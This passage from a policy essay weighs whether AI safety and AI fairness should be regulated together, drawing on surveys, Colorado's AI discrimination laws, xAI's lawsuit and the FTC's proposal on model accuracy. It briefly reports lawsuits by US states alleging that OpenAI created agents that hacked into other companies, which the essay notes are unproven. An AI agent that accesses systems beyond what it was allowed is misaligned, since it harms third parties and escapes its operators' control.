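One narrow definition of AI safety limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. One objection is that much of the field's technical work has no particular connection to catastrophe. Researchers who study how to make a model resist attacks, or how it produces an answer internally, experiment on existing models, and their findings apply to small harms as well as large ones. Under this definition, two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future catastrophe would count as working on safety. The other narrow definition limits the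 field to safety engineering, which would exclude arguments about whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, as well as some proposals for licensing models.

Even the broad definition excludes some of what fairness researchers care about most. It covers the prevention of harm, so it leaves out much work on power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has already harmed. For example, Brian Chen thought the word "safety" would push aside the question of whether an employer should be timing warehouse workers at all, which is partly a question of legitimacy.

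The two philosophers conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their argument is convincing for research, where a technique for one problem may help with another and reading more widely takes little extra effort. It is weaker for legislation, because a law has to specify what a particular company must do, and that may require a much narrower definition than would suit a conference.

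### Clear cases and value judgments

Defenders of a separate category can accept nearly all of this. Courts still argue about whether drivers who find work through an app are employees or contractors, but a salaried accountant is clearly an employee. Similarly, an engineered pandemic and a rejected mortgage are very different events, even if persuasion is hard to place. A legislator who wants to act on catastrophic harm can name the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to another bill, as Scott Wiener did in California.

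Defenders can also admit that frontier rules involve value judgments. OpenAI, for example, set a much lower casualty threshold in its 2026 framework than in its 2025 one. No experiment could show which threshold is right, because the choice depends on how much risk people should accept for a useful technology. Officials make similar choices when they decide how much lead to allow in drinking water. But "political" can mean either that a decision involves values or that the parties take opposite sides on it. Disparate impact is political in both senses, while a casualty threshold involves values but has so far hardly divided the parties.

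Party positions seem to me a poor basis for a permanent boundary, however, because they can change even when the hazard doesn't. Trump's allies attacked a narrow order on cyberattacks as a project for "doomers", but a few months later Trump signed a broader accord.

The defence works for a law with a list of named hazards, but it does not justify treating everything off the list as a partisan quarrel, as the teenager's case shows. The October lawsuits do not separate the two kinds of risk. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI both of harming teenagers and of creating agents that hacked into other companies. Idaho's complaint puts "lost loved ones" in the same sentence as "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse". The states all claim that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tested its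 products. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and is reviewing its misaligned models. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the states prove that claim, a judge can hold the company responsible without classifying either danger. A consumer lawsuit works better for the danger to teenagers than for the collapse of civilisation, because it usually comes after the damage.

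## What surveys and experiments show about attention and party support

Much of the dispute over how to classify AI risks involves two factual claims. People who work on social risks, including Janet Haven, say talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that is already happening. People who want to keep frontier hazards separate say social risks divide the parties, so a broad agenda loses conservative support. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, but mostly on people who don't write laws.

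### Does talk of catastrophe make people forget about bias?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 paid participants. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

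Participants in three groups read five headlines, each followed by a few lines of text. The headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival in the first group, covered its present harms in the second, and covered its benefits in the third. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

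The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The values in the last column are corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested (they had registered 69), and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

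| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
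| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes run counter to the distraction claim, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which just missed significance. This fall gives the claim some support, but it did not reappear in June with a larger sample.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than catastrophes. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the catastrophes included the end of humanity, which suggests that people used the scale loosely.

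The experiments measured opinions soon after one short reading session, so they can't show what years of alarming news coverage would do. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten. The distraction claim, however, is that attention to one danger leaves less for the other. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

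### Why readers can't settle the question for legislators

The most serious version of the distraction claim is about Congress's limited time and staff, since a person can worry about two things at once. A committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend it on mortgage lending, and party leaders have limited time for votes.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into premises. According to these, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI rather than present AI. None of these four effects concerns what newspaper readers think, so Hoes and Gilardi's results could be entirely correct without disproving any of them.

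Swoboda and colleagues doubt the premises themselves. They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment boom, since the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. The executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside academics, politicians and campaigners who had nothing to sell. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that the critics haven't proved their case, and one of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a side in this dispute.

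Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether rises in public attention to AI came before rises in attention from Congress. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, and sorted them by issue frame. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the competition frame as a race with China, and the ethics frame covers bias, human rights, transparency and safety.

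The public influenced how much Congress talked about AI in general and about the innovation frame, but had no special influence on how much it talked about AI's social and ethical effects. About 28% of Congress members' AI tweets used the ethics frame, compared with 5% of the public's. Their interest in the subject seems to have come from somewhere other than the people tweeting at them.

If that still holds, the Zurich experiments are less reassuring for fairness researchers, because Congress could turn to other issues even if voters stayed just as worried about bias. But the study has limits. Schiff warns that one group's tweets can come before another's without causing them, and a tweet takes much less of a politician's time than a hearing does. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, and the ethics frame includes safety, so Schiff's figures can't show concern about catastrophe displacing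 concern about bias.

More recent evidence is indirect. In 2023, when warnings of extinction were most prominent, members of Congress introduced 181 bills related to AI, up from 88 the year before, according to figures cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Total attention to AI was growing, so one subject could gain attention without another losing it. Members of both parties sponsored bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference, and Biden's October executive order covered discrimination as well as weapons. However, bills are easy to introduce, and few of these advanced.

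Funding for work on AI's current harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November 2023, the day of Kamala Harris's London speech, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after spring 2023. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction took attention and money from other causes, but the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT could have hidden some loss. Donors may even have given more because they feared that present harms were being forgotten.

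The best evidence for crowding out comes from Britain's safety summit, which opened on the same day as the philanthropies' announcement. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential danger, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said beforehand that they would leave present harms to other international bodies and national governments. An international summit has some reason to focus on dangers that cross borders, so it is a poor guide to how a national legislature divides its time.

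A proper test of distraction would count hearings, staff assignments and votes by type of harm, before and after 2023, and compare them with what legislators would otherwise have done. That comparison is hard to make. Congress had passed no general law on algorithmic discrimination in the years before anyone there was talking about extinction, so its failure to pass one afterwards is not much evidence of distraction.

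### What moves people to act

Extinction also seems to motivate the public less than other harms from AI. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised, preregistered trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction, the lowest. These scores are points on an index, not percentages of people willing to act.

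More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on a harm that was happening now, or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

The essay compares these scores with events outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that its organisers called a major step forward for PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is a bit unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople were protecting their own neighbourhood.

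Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar result when they tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the widely publicized warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, amid press reports of suicides linked to chatbots. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

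Jobs ranked near the top in one test and in the middle in the other. Concern and action don't match well either. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the most concern about AI-enabled warfare, which is neither an environmental harm nor a standard social risk. Figures on fear of losing control of AI also differ by source. The essay says that surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, found that this fear fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach, who works there, and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%.

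Social Change Lab acknowledged in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise anyone outside it. A British sample also provides no evidence about Republicans and Democrats. Protest is only one route to a law, and a few specialists can get a frontier bill written without it by persuading a committee chair. The public's indifference to extinction therefore doesn't rule out distraction in Congress, though it does make distraction among voters less likely.

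### Do social risks divide the parties?

The fear of losing conservatives is justified only if Republicans and Democrats are further apart on social risks than on frontier hazards. If Democrats simply want more regulation of everything, leaving bias out of a bill will not close the gap.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what government should do. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties.

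Across both years, 52% of the officials favoured auditing hiring systems for bias, the standard remedy for a social risk, and Democrats favoured it more than Republicans did. That gap fits the fear of losing conservatives. But Democrats also showed more support for subsidising US chip manufacturing, which has no obvious link to progressive social causes. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, at 80%. It isn't on the researchers' list of policies that Democrats supported more strongly, which suggests that a social harm doesn't have to divide the parties.

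One item combined three goals by asking about rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". It drew 72% support, with more from Democrats than Republicans, but the result does not show which of the three goals Republicans objected to. The survey also took place before the controversy over Gemini's images and Trump's order on "woke AI". More than half of the officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their opinions may not have been firm.

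For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also studied four debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both the survey and the debates showed broad support across the parties, including for some types of regulation that might seem contentious.

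From this the researchers identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

- how its sponsors define the problem;
- which policy tool they propose, such as a study group or a binding rule;
- who speaks for and against it;
- which existing policy area it lands in.

Sponsors can choose how to present a bill. A legislator who wants to check insurers' pricing software for unfair results, for example, can present the bill as insurance regulation, with actuaries and academics as witnesses, or as a racial justice bill, with civil rights groups as witnesses. The audit is the same, but the second version enters a debate in which the parties took sides long ago. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". They think it became harder after 2022, as lobbyists organised, AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, and mild measures gave way to stricter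 ones.

This account partly supports the people who wanted bias kept out of AI safety, because racial politics is one of the clearest cases of party ownership. It also explains why leaving bias out may not be enough. A frontier bill can set off the same reaction if its policy tool looks like licensing or if conservatives distrust its supporters. The cancelled May order on cyberattacks set off that reaction even though it had nothing to do with race.

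The evidence for the theory is limited. The 2% of legislators who answered the survey about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can show how sponsors avoided conflict but not how often the same tactics failed. None of this early legislation tested how the parties would treat a bill on catastrophic risk.

### The reason given for changing an answer

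Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, come closer to the argument about woke AI. They asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how much they supported adjusting AI output for four reasons: to make it accurate and reliable, to keep it safe, to reduce bias, and to promote what the researchers call aspirational imaginaries. Output adjusted for the last reason shows the world as developers think it should be, even where the data accurately describe the world as it is.

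Accuracy and safety had the most support in both Germany and the United States. Reducing bias and aspirational portrayals had less support, and the drop was larger in Germany. Americans were more favourable to all four goals, and their views were more uniform. Political ideology mattered more in the United States for the aspirational goal.

Separating bias from aspiration is useful because American politicians tend to conflate them. Correcting a generator that draws only male doctors brings its pictures closer to reality, whereas Gemini's pictures of the founders moved further from it. A conservative may object to the second but not the first. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected Republican supporters to resist both kinds of adjustment and to accept adjustments for safety more readily, because Republican leaders had already called platform moderation ideologically biased.

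These questions don't compare social risks with frontier hazards, because the safety category includes invasions of privacy and misuse of copyrighted work as well as instructions for weapons and pathogens. Every question was also about what a model produces. People may feel differently about a biased hiring decision, where someone is denied a job and nobody's speech is at stake.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people choose between regulatory designs. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of invented proposals and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently,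 the researchers could work out how much each one affected the choice.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The American preference for safety was among the strongest. Americans also preferred government to companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Whether people were on the left or the right made no difference to which proposals they preferred.

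The researchers asked separately about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and the preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. The descriptions of policing mentioned bias and surveillance, and those of war mentioned weakening human control. This is modest evidence that people's caution isn't limited to the deadliest uses. But the proposals never made participants weigh bias against catastrophe, and each participant could interpret "safety" differently. The result on ideology also combines data from all seven countries, including China and Brazil, so it could hide a division among Americans.

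### American voters in late 2026

Recent polls find majorities for regulation in both parties. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, while only 12% wanted less. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters online in mid-September whether they prioritized safety or innovation and what they thought of the president's handling of AI. The table shows the party results alongside those for local officials.

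| Question | Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (local officials, 2022) | Hatz and colleagues | 75% | – | 43% |
| Government should regulate AI (local officials, 2023) | Hatz and colleagues | 84% | – | 68% |
| Wants more regulation of AI (October 2026) | Navigator Research | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Puts safety ahead of innovation (September 2026) | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 77% | 73% |
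| Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy (September 2026) | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 15% | 40% |

The last two rows show answers from the same respondents. Democrats and Republicans differed by seven points on the question about safety, which may be sampling error, and by 36 points on the question that mentioned Trump. A party leader's name seems to divide voters far more than the danger does, which is a concern for any plan to keep conservative support by choosing which danger to emphasize.

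Other polls found a similar overall mood. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. In October, 74% of voters in a Harris poll wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026), and 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

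These poll questions are about regulation or safety in general. A Republican who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of chatbots and children, while a Democrat may be thinking of hiring software, and both count towards the same majority. So the polls can't show which harms the parties agree on. An experiment could show this by describing the same bill to some voters as protection against discrimination and to others as protection against catastrophe, then comparing the gap between the parties under each description.

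Some evidence suggests that catastrophic risks divide voters differently than social risks do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead. A bill limited to frontier hazards would therefore avoid the argument about race and sex but face one about China, at least if it would slow American companies down.

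The parties' positions may also harden if one party benefits politically from the issue. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. If that advantage lasts, AI regulation could become identified with the Democratic Party. Republican politicians would then have a reason to oppose any Democratic AI bill, whether it dealt with mortgages or pathogens, even if most of their own voters wanted stricter rules.

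## Rules that follow from the discrimination frame

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Legislators delayed it once and then, in May 2026, replaced it with one that mostly requires notices and explanations. By then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were in court arguing that the original law caused discrimination.

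### What the 2024 act required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The act placed duties on developers, who build the systems, and on deployers, such as employers, banks and landlords, who use them.

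Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Under it, fault depends on whether a company was careful, not on whether it meant harm or whether something went wrong.

Developers had to give their customers documents on a system's training data, its limits and how they had tested it for bias. If they learned that a system had discriminated or probably would, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general and their customers. Most deployers had to:

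- run a risk management programme;
- write an impact assessment every year and after any major change to the system;
- tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in the decision;
- give anyone who was turned down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a person where feasible.

If a company took these steps, the law presumed it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption.

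Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill but objected to it in a letter. He pointed out that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to reconsider. The Trump administration later made a similar objection in court, so disagreement over disparate impact does not follow party lines exactly.

### What a ratio of 0.6 shows

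Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 men and 100 women and passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. With groups of this size, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If each group had only ten applicants and the tool passed five men and three women, the ratio would be the same, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The guideline is therefore unreliable for small employers.

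If the employer still has 80 places and wants equal rates, it passes 40 men and 40 women, which moves ten places from men to women. It needs to move only six places to meet the guideline, since 44 men and 36 women give a ratio of about 0.82.

Whether that change is fair depends on why the tool scored the women lower. It may have taken off points for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children and may not predict how well someone does the job. If so, dropping that factor would narrow the gap and improve the predictions. People who call the change fair usually have a case like this in mind.

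But the scores may also predict performance equally well for both sexes. In that case the ten women who gain places have lower scores than the ten men who lose them, so the employer gets slightly worse hires. People who call the change a distortion are thinking of this case. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so an employer can't use it to work out which one applies.

Federal employment law treats the ratio as the start of an inquiry. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. The applicant can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap. Since 1991 federal law has also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks by race or sex. An employer therefore can't lawfully fix the ratio by lowering the pass mark for women, and has to change what the test measures.

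Some practices fall between the two. A developer could train twenty equally accurate models and sell the one with the smallest gap between men and women. No applicant's score would depend on sex, but the developer would have considered sex when choosing the model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the results, so employers have some reason to worry about acting on disparities as well as ignoring them.

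### The suit by xAI

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. It brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In its complaint, xAI said Colorado was forcing it to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. It also said SB 24-205 was "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law".

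The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

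The department's main argument is about incentives. Deployers had to monitor their results for signs of discrimination and correct them before any court had found a violation. Some disparities are bound to appear, so a company that feared liability would adjust its system until they disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the hiring example, the employer would move the ten places without asking whether the scores were accurate, and the state would have pressured it into treating applicants differently by sex.

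Some companies probably would have reacted that way. But the pressure was weaker than the department suggested, because SB 24-205 required reasonable care rather than equal rates, and an employer could earn the presumption in its favour by assessing the tool and documenting the findings.

The other argument concerns an exemption in the act that, according to the Justice Department (2026), covered discriminatory algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". The actual wording was narrower, exempting AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. This would protect a campaign to find more women applicants more clearly than a tool that preferred women among existing applicants. But it still allowed people to use race and sex for one purpose and not for others, which the department objected to.

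### Is a hiring score speech?

The First Amendment claim depends partly on whether a model's answers count as expression. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supported xAI by citing *Hurley*, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group despite the state's anti-discrimination law. A parade expresses something even though it combines many people's messages, and Cato thinks the same is true of an AI tool. The Court relied on *Hurley* in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it held that social media companies express themselves by choosing which posts to show.

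The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepts this reasoning for chatbots but not for hiring decisions. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the ACLU (2026) agreed that developers make protected editorial choices about tone, sources and subject matter. But it argued that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, and that using a model to do it doesn't turn it into speech. The ACLU cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. The Court treated the sorting as part of illegal hiring, even though arranging advertisements looks at least as much like editing as scoring a résumé does.

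This distinction makes xAI's speech claim weak for résumé screening and somewhat stronger for Grok as an ordinary chatbot. SB 24-205 left general chatbots out of the high-risk category unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. But the exclusion applied only if the chatbot had a usage policy that prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. xAI could therefore keep Grok out of the category by adopting a content rule that the state had described, and courts tend to examine that kind of condition closely.

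### What the 2026 replacement kept and dropped

Polis published a framework in March 2026 that used notices instead of bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk. His office said industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it. He signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The department calls the old law the Anti-Discrimination in AI Act and the new one the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, a title that doesn't mention discrimination.

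The new act applies from 1 January 2027. Some reports in June 2026 still gave the old law's starting date of 30 June, although legislators had replaced it. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) had already told employers in May not to expect the old law to take effect on that date.

Most of the fields are the same as before: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The act applies where automated technology "materially influences" a decision. Developers must still give deployers documentation, and deployers must still notify people and explain a bad outcome. The act drops the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the change as a move from a broad anti-discrimination framework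 to narrower transparency requirements.

Discrimination is still illegal under Colorado's older civil rights laws, and the new act determines who is responsible for it when AI is involved. A developer is responsible only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. If a company sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants and an employer uses it as sold, the developer may share responsibility for a discriminatory result. If the employer instead uses the tool to decide whom to promote to manager, against the developer's instructions, only the employer is responsible.

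In the hiring example, the 0.6 ratio would no longer affect any duty under the AI law itself. A rejected woman would learn that software had influenced the decision and get an explanation, which she could use in a civil rights claim. But the explanation would cover only her own rejection, and employers no longer have to write the annual assessments that could have compared the groups.

The attorney general alone enforces the new act. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. Draft rules from 11 August set out when AI "materially influences" a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as "meaningful human review", according to Byte Back (2026). They also extend some obligations to "midstream" developers, who come between the original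 developer and the deployer. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October.

The final rules also affect the lawsuit's timetable. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement to pause the case. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order covers any replacement passed in the 2026 session, so it applies to the new act too.

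The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, updated on 16 November, shows no such request and no ruling on whether either law is constitutional. The only activity after April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Companies will have to follow the new act from January, but unless the court moves quickly or changes its order, Colorado will be unable to enforce it for some time. The Justice Department may need a new argument, since it challenged a duty to prevent disparate impact that the new act drops.

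### The FTC calls the correction a deception

Federal officials also attacked Colorado's approach through consumer protection law. Trump had asked the FTC in Executive Order 14365 for a statement on the subject, and the commission published a proposal on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices.

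Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and PPC Land set out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies tell the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. The FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".
2. Consumers believe this and rely on it. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check an AI system's answers any further.
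3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal therefore misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes don't count, because the company did not intend them.
4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but it has to do so prominently and keep doing so. A line in the terms of service is not enough.
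5. Obeying a state law is no excuse for deceiving consumers.
6. A state law that requires a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, and federal law displaces it. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never said that Section 5 overrides state law.

The FTC (2026) named Colorado's law as one that "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology. In a footnote, it said the law's May replacement "poses many of the same concerns", mainly because a developer might still be liable for what its customers did. The limits on developers' liability address much of that concern.

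The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only give companies the FTC's interpretation of the law, which courts would not have to accept.

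Kevin Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, thinks the proposal is less sweeping than its language suggests. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) points out that the legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models rather than the models' output. A company may sell a chatbot with progressive views if it doesn't claim otherwise. But the FTC thinks nearly every company implicitly claims otherwise when it sells AI as a tool for solving problems.

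Moriarty adds that the same theory could apply well beyond bias. If users reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest, a company that favours its advertisers would also have to disclose that. A future commission might find this application more useful than the one to ideology.

### Objections, and the commission's best reply

In a joint objection, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that the FTC's idea of distortion assumes an undistorted model that doesn't exist. Developers have to choose which answers to reward before a model is useful, so every finished model reflects somebody's judgment.

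The three groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that, because they have promised readers the truth, they must change their editing or print a prominent notice of their ideology. The examples the FTC worries about, "historical injustices" and "equity", come from one side of politics. A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. The groups also doubt that the FTC would apply its theory evenly. They say the commission took no action against xAI after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

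The ACLU objects that the FTC has misread what consumers expect, arguing that a reasonable person may well expect a hiring tool to obey discrimination law. It cites a British survey in which 91% of adults said AI should treat people fairly, although that measures what people want rather than what they think they are getting. The ACLU also rejects the assumption that correcting for bias makes a model less accurate. It describes a LinkedIn system that recommended jobs to men more often because men looked for work more aggressively, which was unrelated to their qualifications.

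Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC argues that a biased screening tool meets this test because the applicant loses a job or a home, the applicant has no say in which software the company uses, and nobody gains enough to justify the harm. In 2023, the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that the agency said particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

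EPIC reads Section 5 as prohibiting the disparity, while the commission proposes to treat a hidden correction of it as the offence. EPIC's reading is also contestable, because Section 5 doesn't mention discrimination and in 2023 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar interpretation of unfairness by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The commission's best reply is that it would be policing sales claims, which the First Amendment does not protect when they mislead. Suppose a vendor says that its tool ranks applicants purely by how well they will do the job, but then moves ten places to equalise the rates without telling the employer. The employer has not received the product it paid for. Newspaper readers, by contrast, know that editors choose what is printed. EFF and its partners accept that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that secretly builds a product different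 from the one it describes.

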